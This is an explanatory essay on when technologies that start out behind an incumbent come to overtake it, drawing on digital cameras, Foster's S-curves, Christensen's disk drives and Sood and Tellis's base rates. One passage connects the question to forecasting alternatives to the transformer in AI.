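# Successor technologies that start out inferior, and when they overtake

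## What it means for a technology to start behind and overtake

Many technologies perform worse at first than the ones they later replace. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam, for instance, was slower than a fast sailing ship. Management scholars and economists have studied these replacements since at least the 1980s, usually to advise the firms that stood to lose from them. Forecasters use this research to judge whether and when a technology that is behind today will overtake the leading one.

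Digital photography is one example. In December 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at the film maker Eastman Kodak, got an electronic camera working. It weighed 8 pounds, was the size of a toaster and stored black-and-white images of 0.01 megapixels (10,000 picture elements) on a cassette tape, according to The Star's *If only Kodak had phased out celluloid sooner* (2005). Colleagues kept asking when consumers could use a camera like it. In an interview for PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson recalled asking Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would equal 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him 2 million for colour, 200 times as many as his camera had. He applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and estimated 15 to 20 years. A 200-fold increase takes between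 seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years at two years each and about 19 at two and a half.

Kodak launched its first digital camera 18 years later. Sasson rightly calls the forecast lucky. The Apple QuickTake 100 of 1994, which Kodak manufactured, had a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*. That is about 0.3 megapixels, or 15% of Sasson's target, so a product came on time but with lower picture quality than he had aimed for. By 2001, Minolta had announced a 5.2-megapixel camera at a list price under $700, according to Laser Focus World's *Digital cameras break through the resolution barrier* (2001). In 2003, digital cameras outsold film cameras in the United States for the first time, by 12.5 million to 12.1 million, according to trade association figures in CBS News' *Digital Dooms Some Kodak Cameras*.

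Anyone who compared film and digital pictures in 1976, or even in 1994, would have picked film. Kodak's managers asked Sasson why anybody would want to take a picture this way, a fair question given the picture they saw. A forecaster who goes by the current level will back the established technology and miss cases like this one. Going by the trend may lead them to back the newcomer, but that is also risky because many technologies improve quickly for a while and then stall before catching up.

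### The basic terms

The incumbent is the technology that currently dominates a use, and a challenger is a technology that could replace it. The challenger is trailing while it performs worse than the incumbent on a chosen performance measure. A performance measure is a number that matters to most buyers and that a forecaster can track for both technologies, such as capacity for computer storage. The performance frontier is the best performance that any available technology has reached by a given date. In 1994 film set the frontier for picture resolution, and no improvement in electronic sensors had yet moved it.

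The same history can be an overtaking or steady progress by a single technology, depending on what counts as one technology. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, distinguish technologies by their scientific principle. By that definition, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and light-emitting diodes are three lighting technologies, while a better filament is an improvement within the first.

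### Foster's two curves

The standard picture of how one technology overtakes another comes from the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Its fourth chapter is titled "The S-curve: A new forecasting tool". An S-curve shows a technology's performance rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again as effort on it accumulates.

The horizontal axis of Foster's chart measures effort, such as money or years of researchers' work, rather than calendar time, so a technology that nobody works on stays where it is however many years pass. The incumbent's curve climbs steeply, then flattens as it nears a physical or design limit. The challenger works on a different principle with a higher limit. Its curve begins later and lower, then steepens while the incumbent's flattens, and the two cross.

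A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

P = L / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀)))

Here P is performance, E is cumulative effort, L is the limit, k sets the steepness and E₀ is the effort at which the technology is halfway to its limit. The gain from one more unit of effort is then kP(1 − P/L). In an invented example, the incumbent has a limit of 100 and stands at 95, the challenger has a limit of 300 and stands at 15, and k is the same for both. The next unit of effort yields 4.75k for the incumbent and 14.25k for the challenger. The challenger already gains three times as much from the same effort, though its performance is less than a sixth of the incumbent's. It will still be far behind for a long time. If both receive equal effort, then after half the effort the challenger needs to draw level, it stands at about 42 and the incumbent at about 98.

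Nobody knows L for a young technology. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth with no limit, so a forecaster cannot tell from the first few data points where the curve will flatten.

In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) describe Foster's explanation for why performance improves slowly at first. Researchers are still exploring, and many of their experiments fail. They learn which designs are dead ends, but very little of that knowledge improves measured performance. Later the field settles on a design, and the problems become narrower and better defined. People can then build on what they already know, so each unit of effort improves performance more. Progress slows again near the end, when the easy gains within that design have run out.

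*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that first versions are almost always terrible, which fits Foster, but also that improvement right after the first version is very quick, which seems to contradict the slow start in Foster's picture. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months on average for more than 15 years. Part of the conflict comes from measuring progress differently. Korzekwa starts measuring at the first working device, when much of the flat stretch may already be over, and counts doublings, while Foster's picture shows absolute gains. Digital cameras improved thirtyfold between 1975 and 1994, from 0.01 to 0.3 megapixels, but that gain would hardly be visible on a chart tall enough to include the best film, at around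 16 megapixels. Korzekwa also offers these patterns as impressions he has not tested statistically, and puts the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at roughly 50%.

The cameras did speed up, even when one counts doublings. From the prototype to the QuickTake, resolution doubled a little more often than once every four years. From the QuickTake to the Minolta it doubled about every 20 months. Someone who extended the first trend in 1994 would have expected a 5-megapixel consumer camera around 2009, eight years too late. (The first rate is rough, since it compares a laboratory prototype with a product in the shops.)

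Sood and Tellis, however, collected performance histories for 36 technologies in seven markets and found that most did not follow an S-curve. Progress came in spurts, separated by long periods of no improvement. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained it. This complicates Foster's account, because a technology that has stopped improving may not have reached its limit, and one that has been overtaken may retake the lead.

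Gans and colleagues raise a different objection. If the curve's shape depends on whether people explore or exploit what they already have, it partly reflects their choices and is not a fixed property of the technology. They compare two electric-car companies that both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept working on the batteries, whose cost fell 90% between 2010 and 2018. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 vehicles and went into liquidation in 2013, after more than $1 billion of investment. Because the comparison covers only two firms, chosen after the outcome was known, it cannot show that exploration generally works better. It does show that firms can invest in the same technology in very different ways, and a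 forecaster who only adds up the money will miss the difference.

Foster's picture remains useful only as a way of asking questions. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the S-curve prompts people to ask which performance measure to plot, but it "is not a magic forecasting tool".

### Four dates for one overtaking

"Overtake" can refer to at least four events. The performance crossover occurs when the challenger exceeds the incumbent on the same measure. The demand crossover occurs when the challenger becomes good enough for the incumbent's customers, whether or not it has caught up with the incumbent. This idea is best known from Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives. The cost crossover occurs when the challenger delivers the same service more cheaply. The market crossover occurs when the challenger's yearly market share exceeds the incumbent's.

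For digital cameras, three of these dates fell close together. In Sony-sponsored research released in early 2000, photography students judged 3-megapixel images as good as ordinary photographs at the standard 4-by-6-inch print size. Sony had digital cameras to sell, so the result should be treated with some caution, but it is roughly what a demand crossover looks like. Matching the best film took about 16 megapixels. Kodak and a rival team announced sensors of that size in late 2000, and the rival team expected its chip to be in high-end cameras as early as 2002. The market crossover in the United States followed in 2003.

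The dates can also be far apart. Incandescent lamps still dominated sales when Sood and Tellis wrote in 2010, although other kinds of lamp had already passed them in performance. And a single pair of technologies can have many cost crossovers. A steamship had to carry its own coal, which took up room for paying cargo, so sail remained cheaper beyond a certain distance. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, explains that this distance grew as engines got more power from the same coal. The date when steam became cheaper than sail therefore depends on the route.

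The research literature can use different terms for these crossovers. Sood and Tellis call the performance crossover "technology disruption" and the market crossover "demand disruption." The second term is easy to confuse with the demand crossover.

### Why forecasters of AI care

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. The transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017, is the incumbent because most leading AI models use it.

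Research on an approach that trails the transformer takes effort now but advances the frontier only later, if at all. If the approach does eventually overtake the transformer, anyone who divided frontier progress by total research effort in the years before will have wrongly counted that work as wasted. This error distorts estimates of the returns parameter (the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once), and therefore forecasts of AI speeding up its own development.

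### The order of the judgement

A forecaster who has a particular challenger in view can take the questions in this order:

1. Choose the measure. Resolution, price and convenience can each give a different winner and a different date, so this comes before any data.
2. Take a base rate, meaning the share of comparable challengers that did overtake. Doing this before studying the case in detail guards against a good story.
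3. Measure the improvement rate of both technologies, per year or per unit of effort. The incumbent is usually improving too.
4. Calculate a date, with a range around it. Sasson's method was the simplest possible: divide the gap by the rate. He held the target still at the quality of 110 film, which is reasonable for a demand crossover and would be a mistake for a performance crossover against an incumbent that keeps getting better.
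5. Check what the calculation leaves out. The first thing is complements, which are whatever users need alongside a technology to benefit from it. Hybrid cars could use the existing fuel stations while electric cars had to wait for chargers, a contrast that comes up in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*. Then comes funding, since somebody has to pay for the work during the years when the challenger is worse. Last is the incumbent's response: its makers may find new room for improvement, or build the challenger's best parts into their own product. Any of these can delay the date from step 4 by years, or mean that it never comes.

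## Choosing the measure, with Christensen's disk drives as the example

In 1981 a small disk drive could be better or worse than a large one, depending on the computer it went into. A disk drive stores data magnetically on spinning disks, and the industry named its drives by the diameter of those disks. Makers of minicomputers, the desk-side machines that firms such as Wang and DEC sold, used 8-inch drives. Drives with 5.25-inch disks had reached the market less than a year before. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, compared a typical drive of each kind:

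| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megabytes, MB) | 60 | 10 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | 566 | 150 |
| Weight (pounds) | 21 | 6 |
| Access time (milliseconds, lower is better) | 30 | 160 |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Cost of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

A minicomputer maker would have picked the 8-inch drive without much thought. It held six times as much data as the smaller drive, found data five times as fast, cost a quarter as much per megabyte and even held more per cubic inch. The smaller drive was better only when comparing whole units. It took up less room, weighed less and cost $1,000 less, and those were the measures that mattered to someone designing a desktop computer.

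The two cost rows rank the drives in opposite order, and both are correct. A buyer who needs 10 megabytes can pay $2,000 for the small drive or $3,000 for the large one, and has no use for the large drive's other 50 megabytes. A buyer who needs 40 megabytes would have to spend $8,000 on four small drives, compared with $3,000 for one large drive. The four small drives are also bigger and heavier than the one 8-inch drive, at 600 cubic inches and 24 pounds in total. Which option is cheaper, and even which is smaller, depends on how much data the buyer wants to store.

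### Christensen's data

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, chose to study disk drives because product generations followed each other quickly. He assembled the specifications of every model that any company worldwide introduced between 1975 and 1994. Much of the information came from Disk/Trend Report, an industry publication, and he also interviewed more than sixty executives. From these records he could tell which firm introduced each new technology first and how the technology affected capacity and speed.

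Christensen wanted to explain why leading disk-drive firms kept failing. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. The data did not support his first guess, that technology moved too fast for them. When the established makers of 14-inch drives brought out 8-inch models, these performed about as well as the newcomers' models but arrived about two years late. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model.

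### Two targets for the 8-inch drive

The 14-inch drive was the standard in mainframes, the large central computers of the time. In figures that Christensen published in 1993, the average 14-inch drive of 1978 held 350 MB and the average 8-inch drive held 20. From then on, 8-inch capacity grew about 50% a year and 14-inch capacity about 22%. The median-priced mainframe came with about 160 MB of disk capacity in 1976, and that amount grew about 17% a year, which puts it at about 219 MB in 1978. (The 1997 book starts from 130 MB in 1974 and has it growing 15% a year. The two series differ by less than 4% for 1978.)

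For a performance crossover, the 8-inch drive had to match the capacity of the 14-inch drive, which was 350 MB and growing 22% a year, but for a demand crossover it only had to match what the median mainframe used, which was 219 MB and growing 17% a year. At constant growth rates, the demand crossover comes about four years before the performance crossover. The calculation is in a later section.

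By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives had enough capacity for lower-end mainframes and began to replace 14-inch drives in them. Makers were by then producing 8-inch drives in much larger numbers, and their cost per megabyte had started higher than that of 14-inch drives but was now lower. They also suffered less from vibration. Eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

The median is only a rough guide to when the switch begins, because the customers who need least can move first. "Demand" is also an imperfect name for this series, which records the capacity that came with computers at the prices of the day. Buyers would probably have taken more if drives had been cheaper. What customers ask for can also differ from what they buy. According to Christensen, mainframe makers between 1978 and 1980 wanted drives of 300 to 400 MB, while the median machine in his earlier series had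 about 220 to 300 MB. A forecaster who used the makers' requests as the target would have predicted too late a date for the demand crossover.

### Smaller drives did not have to catch up

Disk drives only partly fit the short summaries of Christensen, which often describe a cheap product that improves until it beats the expensive one. The 8-inch drive was gaining on the 14-inch drive in capacity, but the next two generations hardly gained on their predecessors. Capacity in 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives grew along roughly parallel lines because manufacturers used much the same components in all of them. A better recording head raised the capacity of every size, and the larger disk still had more surface to write on.

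Suppose both drives in the 1981 table had improved by 50% a year. After five years the 8-inch drive would hold about 456 MB and the 5.25-inch drive about 76 MB. The ratio would still be six to one, and the gap would have grown from 50 MB to 380 MB, so a chart of capacity would not show the smaller drive catching up. But the capacity of the median minicomputer grew only about 25% a year. A minicomputer maker who wanted 40 MB in 1981 would want about 122 MB five years later. The 5.25-inch drive would have gone from meeting a quarter of that requirement to meeting more than 60% of it.

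The 3.5-inch drive followed the same pattern, and Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, misjudged it despite careful market research. In early 1985 Seagate had working 3.5-inch prototypes, which it showed to its customers. The customers wanted 40 to 60 MB for their next machines, but the prototypes offered 20 MB at a higher cost per megabyte. Seagate's executives cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and had sales of $113 million in its first year, nearly all to the computer maker Compaq. The drives went mainly into portable computers and small desktop models, whose buyers accepted less capacity in return for a light, rugged drive that used little power.

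Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the year such drives reached the capacity that ordinary desktop computers required. By then the industry had shipped nearly $750 million worth of them. Christensen thinks Seagate's executives read their own market accurately, and he seems right. Their customers accurately described what they needed in 1985. But nobody asked how fast that need was growing compared with the drives' capacity, and most of the first buyers of 3.5-inch drives were not Seagate's customers.

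### Sustaining and disruptive technologies

Christensen calls a technology sustaining if it gives existing customers more of what they value. It can be a small refinement or a radical and expensive change. A disruptive technology gives those customers less of what they value but has other qualities that matter to a different, usually newer, group of buyers. Most disruptive drives were technically simple and combined off-the-shelf parts in a new arrangement.

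Thin-film heads are Christensen's main example of a hard sustaining technology. Manufacturers had long machined heads, the tiny electromagnets that read and write data, from a magnetic ceramic called ferrite, and used them with oxide-coated disks. Between 1976 and 1989 that combination raised density from 1 to 20 megabits per square inch, and then progress began to level off. Thin-film heads and disks, made with methods from the chip industry, took over and kept density rising at its historical rate. Foster's picture of two crossing curves works here because everyone wanted higher density and could measure it the same way.

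Established firms led the change to thin-film heads. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on them. Some sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

The same firms also led the move from removable disk packs to the 14-inch Winchester drive, which sealed the heads and disks inside a dust-free housing. The heads could then fly much closer to the disk surface and store data more densely. Mainframe makers wanted the higher density and bought the new drives from the companies that had sold them the old ones.

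The 2.5-inch drive is harder to classify from its specifications. It held significantly less than the 3.5-inch drive, just as earlier smaller drives had held less than their predecessors, but this time the leading makers' customers wanted the smaller drive. Conner was already selling 3.5-inch drives to laptop manufacturers, who needed something smaller and lighter when they moved on to notebook computers. Conner announced a 2.5-inch drive in early 1990 and had 95% of the market by the end of the year.

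| New technology | Capacity against its predecessor | Did the leading makers' customers want it at first? | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-film heads | Higher | Yes | Established firms |
| 14-inch Winchester | Higher | Yes | Established firms |
| 8-inch drive | Lower | No | Entrants |
| 5.25-inch drive | Lower | No | Entrants |
| 3.5-inch drive | Lower | No | Entrants |
| 2.5-inch drive | Lower | Yes | Established firms, after an entrant's start |

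The fourth column of the table matches the third but not the second. However, the last row fits less neatly than Christensen suggests. He writes that established firms led in "literally every case" of sustaining change, but a newcomer, Prairietek, announced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and briefly had nearly all of the $30 million market. It was bankrupt by late 1991. Conner led only if "led" means ending up on top rather than being first.

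Firms that challenged incumbents on the established measure generally did badly. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) followed disk-drive makers from 1975 to 1990. Firms that entered new markets with proven components were significantly more likely to survive than firms that entered established markets with new, better-performing ones. In a simpler count by Christensen, also reported there, the success rate was 65% for entering a new market with proven technology and 11% for entering an established market with any technology. These figures describe companies in one industry. They are not base rates for technologies, because a technology can succeed after its pioneers have gone bankrupt, as the 2.5-inch drive did. The next section looks for such base rates and considers how well Christensen's theory holds up outside disk drives.

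### When buyers accept the inferior product

In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), the strategy scholar Ron Adner explains why a buyer might choose a drive that holds less, even though spare capacity does no harm. He uses a mathematical model of buyers and computer simulations. In the model, each buyer has a functional threshold, the minimum performance below which a product is useless to them. Above it, each further improvement still adds value, but less than the one before. Once both products are past the threshold, the buyer weighs the extra value of the better one against its extra price.

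A simple formula with this property (a stand-in for Adner's fuller model) is:

V = A(1 − T/P)

P is the drive's capacity, T is the threshold, V is what the capacity above T is worth to the buyer, and A is the upper limit on V. In an invented example, T is 40 MB, A is $4,000, and the incumbent's drive costs $1,000 more than the challenger's.

At first the challenger holds 60 MB and the incumbent 360 MB. Under the formula, they are worth about $1,333 and $3,556 to the buyer, who pays the extra $1,000 for the incumbent because it is worth about $2,222 more. Later both drives hold four times as much, 240 MB and 1,440 MB, so the challenger still has a sixth of the incumbent's capacity. But the drives are now worth about $3,333 and $3,889, and the buyer chooses the challenger because the $556 difference in value is less than the $1,000 difference in price.

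If the buyer's threshold had also quadrupled, to 160 MB, every ratio in the formula would be unchanged and the buyer would still choose the incumbent. The buyer switches only if performance grows faster than need, as it did in disk drives, where capacity grew by around 50% a year and the needs of minicomputer and desktop users grew by around 25%.

Adner stresses the price of the whole product over the price per unit of performance. A buyer who needs no more capacity saves money by choosing the cheaper drive, even if its price per megabyte is higher. This is why the 5.25-inch drive could attract desktop makers in 1981 at four times the 8-inch drive's cost per megabyte.

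He also considers whether two groups of buyers value the same improvements. If they want entirely different things, each technology stays in its own market. If the overlap is large and equal in both directions, the two technologies compete for both groups. An inferior technology displaces the incumbent when the overlap is one-sided, as with disk drives. Minicomputer makers could use the 5.25-inch drive once its capacity increased, but the 8-inch drive was too big for a small desktop machine, whatever its capacity.

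Adner developed the model to explain Christensen's cases, so its fit to them is weak evidence for it. The model still helps a forecaster, who can estimate the buyer's threshold and the price difference, and check whether buyers still pay extra for more performance.

### Rules for choosing a measure

1. Name the buyers before choosing the measure. "Has the 5.25-inch drive overtaken the 8-inch drive?" has no single answer for 1981. Adding "for minicomputer makers" gives it one.
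2. Decide which crossover the forecast is about, since that settles whether to compare the challenger with the best incumbent product or with the customers' requirement. A 5.25-inch drive could take over a minicomputer maker's orders without being the largest drive on sale.
3. Write the requirement down as a number with its own growth rate, and prefer what people use to what they ask for.
4. Measure what the buyer actually pays for. People buy whole drives, so cost per megabyte misleads when one buyer needs 10 megabytes and another needs 60.
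5. Treat some requirements as pass or fail. Before the 8-inch drive, minicomputer makers could not put a disk drive in their desk-side machines, because 14-inch models were too big and too expensive. More capacity would not have helped.
6. Fix the measure before looking at the trend. Almost any challenger is ahead on something, and a forecaster who may switch measures afterwards can always find one that favours it.

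The chosen measure can still be wrong, and sales are often the first sign. If a product sells in quantity despite ranking clearly worse on that measure, its buyers either have lower requirements than the forecaster assumed or care about something else. The industry shipped $750 million of 3.5-inch drives before Seagate sold any, so an observer should have realized that capacity was not all that mattered to buyers. It helps to ask what those buyers liked about the product and add that to the comparison.

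Another warning sign is that the incumbent's performance increasingly exceeds what its typical customer uses. In 1978, the average 14-inch drive held about 60% more than the median mainframe came with, and the gap was growing. Some of the extra capacity went to scientific and supercomputer users who wanted it, but capacity was becoming a worse predictor of what everyone else would buy next. If customers also stop paying extra for the top models, they are probably no longer choosing by that measure.

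A forecaster should also be suspicious if all the evidence about what buyers want comes from the incumbent's customers. In 1985 Seagate's customers were right that 20 MB was too little for them, but they couldn't speak for the people who would soon want portable computers.

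## How often technologies that start behind overtake

Estimating how often challengers succeed requires a sample that includes the failures. Christensen's cases don't provide one, because he collected them to explain why leading firms lose. A forecaster who reads only his books will conclude that challengers usually succeed.

### A count that includes the failures

The most useful count comes from the 36 technologies that Sood and Tellis followed in seven markets: electrical lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. They chose markets that had at least two technologies, and they wanted a mix of old and young markets and some overlap with earlier research. Within each market they included every technology that any firm had ever sold, even those that never left a niche. Including every technology matters most, because it meant they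 could not pick just the challengers that make a good story.

They gave each market one main performance measure, such as lumens per watt for lighting, and rated each technology by its best product. A technology makes a "lower attack" if it performs worse than the best existing technology when it first goes on sale, and an "upper attack" if it performs better. The two main outcomes they recorded were the performance crossover and what they call firm disruption, when a firm selling the new technology passes the previous leader's market share.

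Their 2010 working paper gives most results as percentages. Converted back into numbers of technologies, they are:

| | Started behind | Started ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 17 | 19 |
| Newcomer to the market introduced it | 8 | 11 |
| Cheaper than the best existing technology at entry | 2 | 2 |
| Performance crossover | 6 | 14 |
| Firm disruption | 5 | 3 |

Six of the 17 technologies that started behind (35%) later overtook the older technology. Sood and Tellis report the same six as 16% of all 36 technologies, but the 35% rate is the relevant one for a forecaster who already knows that a challenger is behind.

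The choice of denominator also affects Sood and Tellis's best-known conclusion, stated in the abstract of their 2011 article, that technologies making a lower attack "rarely disrupt firms". Five out of 36 is only 14%, but five out of 17 is 29%, which is more than the 16% for technologies that started ahead.

Unlike the raw counts, their statistical model estimates that starting behind lowers the hazard of firm disruption, meaning the chance in any year that it happens if it has not happened yet. The raw counts deserve more trust here because the model estimates the separate effects of six characteristics from only eight firm disruptions. It also implies that the hazard of a performance crossover is about one thirty-seventh as high for a newcomer's technology as for an established firm's, although the working paper's raw shares are close, at 57% and 63%. With a gap that large between the model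 and the raw figures, the sample is probably too small for the model.

### Two corrections to the count

The 35% is probably a little low, because the 36 technologies include the first one in each market, which had no incumbent in the data to overtake. Incandescent lighting, for example, counts as starting behind even though it was the first of the electric lamps. Five technologies that started ahead have no recorded crossover, most likely because they were also the first in their markets. If so, the other two of the seven first technologies are among the 17 that started behind, which leaves 15 that had an incumbent to overtake. Six of those 15 did so, or 40%.

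Some challengers had also not had enough time to overtake when the data ended. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which went on sale in 1971, were still behind at that point but have since become the most efficient lamps on the market. Counting them as a success brings the total to seven out of 15, or 47%.

Sood and Tellis checked for this problem by splitting the sample by date of entry. They found crossovers for 8 of the 18 technologies that entered before 1960 and 12 of the 18 that entered later. Their claim that even the later group had at least 40 years to overtake cannot be right, since a technology from 1971 had had at most 39 years when the working paper appeared. The split also mixes technologies that started behind with those that started ahead, so it can't show whether those that start behind have become more likely to overtake.

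The same mixing makes their estimate of when crossovers happen unreliable. They find that the hazard is highest soon after a technology enters the market and declines later. But technologies that start ahead have nothing to catch up on, so including them would by itself produce an early peak. The result therefore doesn't establish that a challenger still trailing after ten or fifteen years will never overtake, and LEDs needed more than 30 years to do so.

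### A lead can change hands more than once

Sood and Tellis found four cases in which the performance curves of competing technologies crossed repeatedly, two in computer memory and two in lighting. Their earlier article *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) covered 14 technologies in four markets. In those markets, too, progress did not follow a single S-curve, and the curves of rival technologies could cross several times or not at all.

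Uneven progress makes such reversals likely, because when two rivals are close, a single improvement can change which is ahead. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, described progress as a series of steps with waits between them. Across 25 technologies in six markets, their model predicted performance better than smooth curves such as the Gompertz curve. Technologies with long average waits still made large steps.

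A challenger can pass the incumbent and then fall behind again, so the wording of a forecasting question matters. "Will the challenger exceed the incumbent at some point before 2040?" is more likely to resolve yes than "Will the challenger be ahead in 2040?" A base rate that counts any crossover applies only to the first question. Market leadership seems to be more stable, since Sood and Tellis found no repeated crossings in sales or in which firm led.

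### Whether the winners can be picked out in advance

Sood and Tellis also tested how well their model could predict performance crossovers. They removed one technology at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the outcome for the one removed. Using only what was known at entry, the model correctly identified 75% of the 20 technologies that went on to have a crossover and 63% of the 16 that did not. That means 15 correct predictions of a crossover and about 6 false alarms, so a predicted crossover happened about 71% of the time. Predicting a crossover for every technology would have been right 56% of the time. The improvement is modest for a model with five explanatory variables, and Sood and Tellis chose the cutoff for a positive prediction to balance missed crossovers against false alarms. The equation for performance crossovers leaves out whether a technology started behind.

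Only two of the 17 technologies that started behind cost less than the best existing technology at entry, although Christensen describes disruptive technologies as typically cheaper. Low price did raise the hazard of disruption in the model. A forecaster can reasonably treat a low price as a favorable sign for a challenger, though the finding is based on only four cheap technologies in the whole sample.

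The result also depends on the measure. When Sood and Tellis reanalyzed the printer market using resolution per dollar instead of resolution, four of the five technologies started behind and only the inkjet overtook, passing the dot-matrix printer in 1987.

### Christensen's own cases

Christensen's general answer to unfavourable statistics was that the measures were too blunt, and that a close look at individual cases would show the theory working in industry after industry. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined all 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. For each example they surveyed and interviewed one or more experts, such as historians of the industry. To avoid influencing the answers, they did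 not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview.

They asked about four elements of the theory:

| Element | Cases where it held | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvement went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were capable of responding | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered because of the disruption | 48 | 62% |
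| All four | 7 | 9% |

The article itself lists the exceptions (24, 60, 30 and 29 cases), which are easy to mistake for the cases that fit.

The low total is mostly due to the second element, usually called overshoot. At most 17 cases could have fitted even if the other three elements had held everywhere. Overshoot also matters most to a forecaster, because it lets a challenger win customers before it matches the incumbent. Disk-drive capacity grew faster than customers' needs, but in local computer networks users kept finding ways to use the extra speed. Hand-drawn animation lost to computer animation because it was too expensive, which is a cost crossover. A health-care expert, asked about surgery, wondered what overshoot would even mean: "too little risk of death?" A forecaster should therefore not assume that a demand crossover will come years before the performance crossover without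 evidence from the market in question.

In a reply collected in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are few for 77 industries. The first objection weakens his case, since adding conditions can only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them. The second is partly fair, because most cases depend on one person's opinion. Still, even a bare majority would fit the theory only if the experts had wrongly ruled out 32 cases.

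Neither the 9% nor the 62% is a base rate for overtaking. The interviews tested a theory about why firms fail, and a technology can lose while the firm that sold it does well. Disney, the leader in hand-drawn animation, worked with the computer-animation studio Pixar and later bought it. The sample is also unsuitable because Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases as examples of disruption. Even some of these were not clear victories. Catalogue sales and department stores, for instance, coexisted.

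### Lepore's criticism and Christensen's replies

A year earlier, in "The Disruption Machine" (*The New Yorker*, June 2014), the historian Jill Lepore had argued that Christensen hand-picked his examples and judged the outcomes too early. Seagate, which cancelled its first 3.5-inch drive, was still the largest disk-drive maker in 1997. An industry expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed agreed with Christensen that Seagate had overlooked the smaller drive, but called its loss of the lead temporary. He said that Seagate and other companies responded effectively to such threats most of the time.

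Christensen replied in an interview later that month that people had twisted the word disruption to "justify whatever they wanted to do in the first place". Four years later, Christensen (2018) and his co-authors wrote in a review of the research that the theory's core concepts "remain widely misunderstood".

They have a point about loose usage, but it doesn't answer the objection about selection. A forecaster needs a definition that works before the outcome is known. Christensen's own forecasts suggest how hard that is, since he expected both 1.8-inch disk drives and medical ultrasound to displace their rivals and neither did. Anyone can apply the definition "worse than the incumbent when it went on sale" at launch. It may also be close to what Christensen meant, because Sood and Tellis found that a new technology almost always offers something new that a niche group values, so most of their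 17 would probably count as potentially disruptive under his definition too.

Christensen was right that established firms can be slow for reasons other than incompetence. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami modelled when disk-drive makers chose to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. A firm that already sells the old product gains less from the new one, because some of the new sales replace its own old ones. Igami attributes more than half of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers to this effect, known as cannibalization. In the theoretical model in *Disruptive Timing*, an established firm deliberately waits while the new technology improves, then adopts it and shares the market with the newcomer. The firm survives in that case although the old technology loses, which is one more reason to count firms and technologies separately.

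### What a forecaster can use

A reasonable starting estimate is that a technology already on sale but behind the incumbent on the main measure has a 40% chance of exceeding it at some point over the following decades. This lies between the raw count of 35% and the corrected count of 47%. With only 17 cases, the 95% interval around the raw figure runs from about 17% to 59%, and the true uncertainty is probably wider because this calculation treats technologies from the same market as independent.

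A better starting estimate for the market crossover is 30%, because five of the 17 cases led to firm disruption, and Sood and Tellis report that a crossover in total sales generally came with it or soon after. Firm disruption followed the performance crossover by roughly ten years on average, though it may never follow. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring market entry or survival during disruptive technology innovation*, stress that a new technology does not always displace the old one and some customers use both.

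An incumbent is more likely to be overtaken by some challenger than by any particular one. If it faces three challengers, each with an independent 35% chance of overtaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. The true figure is probably lower, because real challengers are not independent. An incumbent that stops improving helps all of them at once. King and Baatartogtokh describe something similar among firms. In at least 30% of their cases, so many newcomers rushed into a market that some were likely to find the best business model, even though most failed. A forecaster can therefore expect the incumbent to lose eventually and still think that each challenger will probably fail.

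These studies give no base rate for overtaking by a particular date. Whether a technology overtakes by then depends on the size of the gap and how fast each technology is improving. The studies also don't cover approaches that exist only in research laboratories. Every technology in the Sood and Tellis sample had reached the market, so the sample leaves out the many that failed earlier, and 40% is almost certainly too high for an approach without a product.

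Their count also covers only technologies that work on different scientific principles. All magnetic disk drives count as one technology, so it would not include the 8-inch drive overtaking the 14-inch drive. Two neural network designs would probably count as one technology too. For them the 40% is only an analogy, and a forecaster should be quick to move away from it once there are measurements of both designs.

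## Measuring the improvement rate instead of the current level

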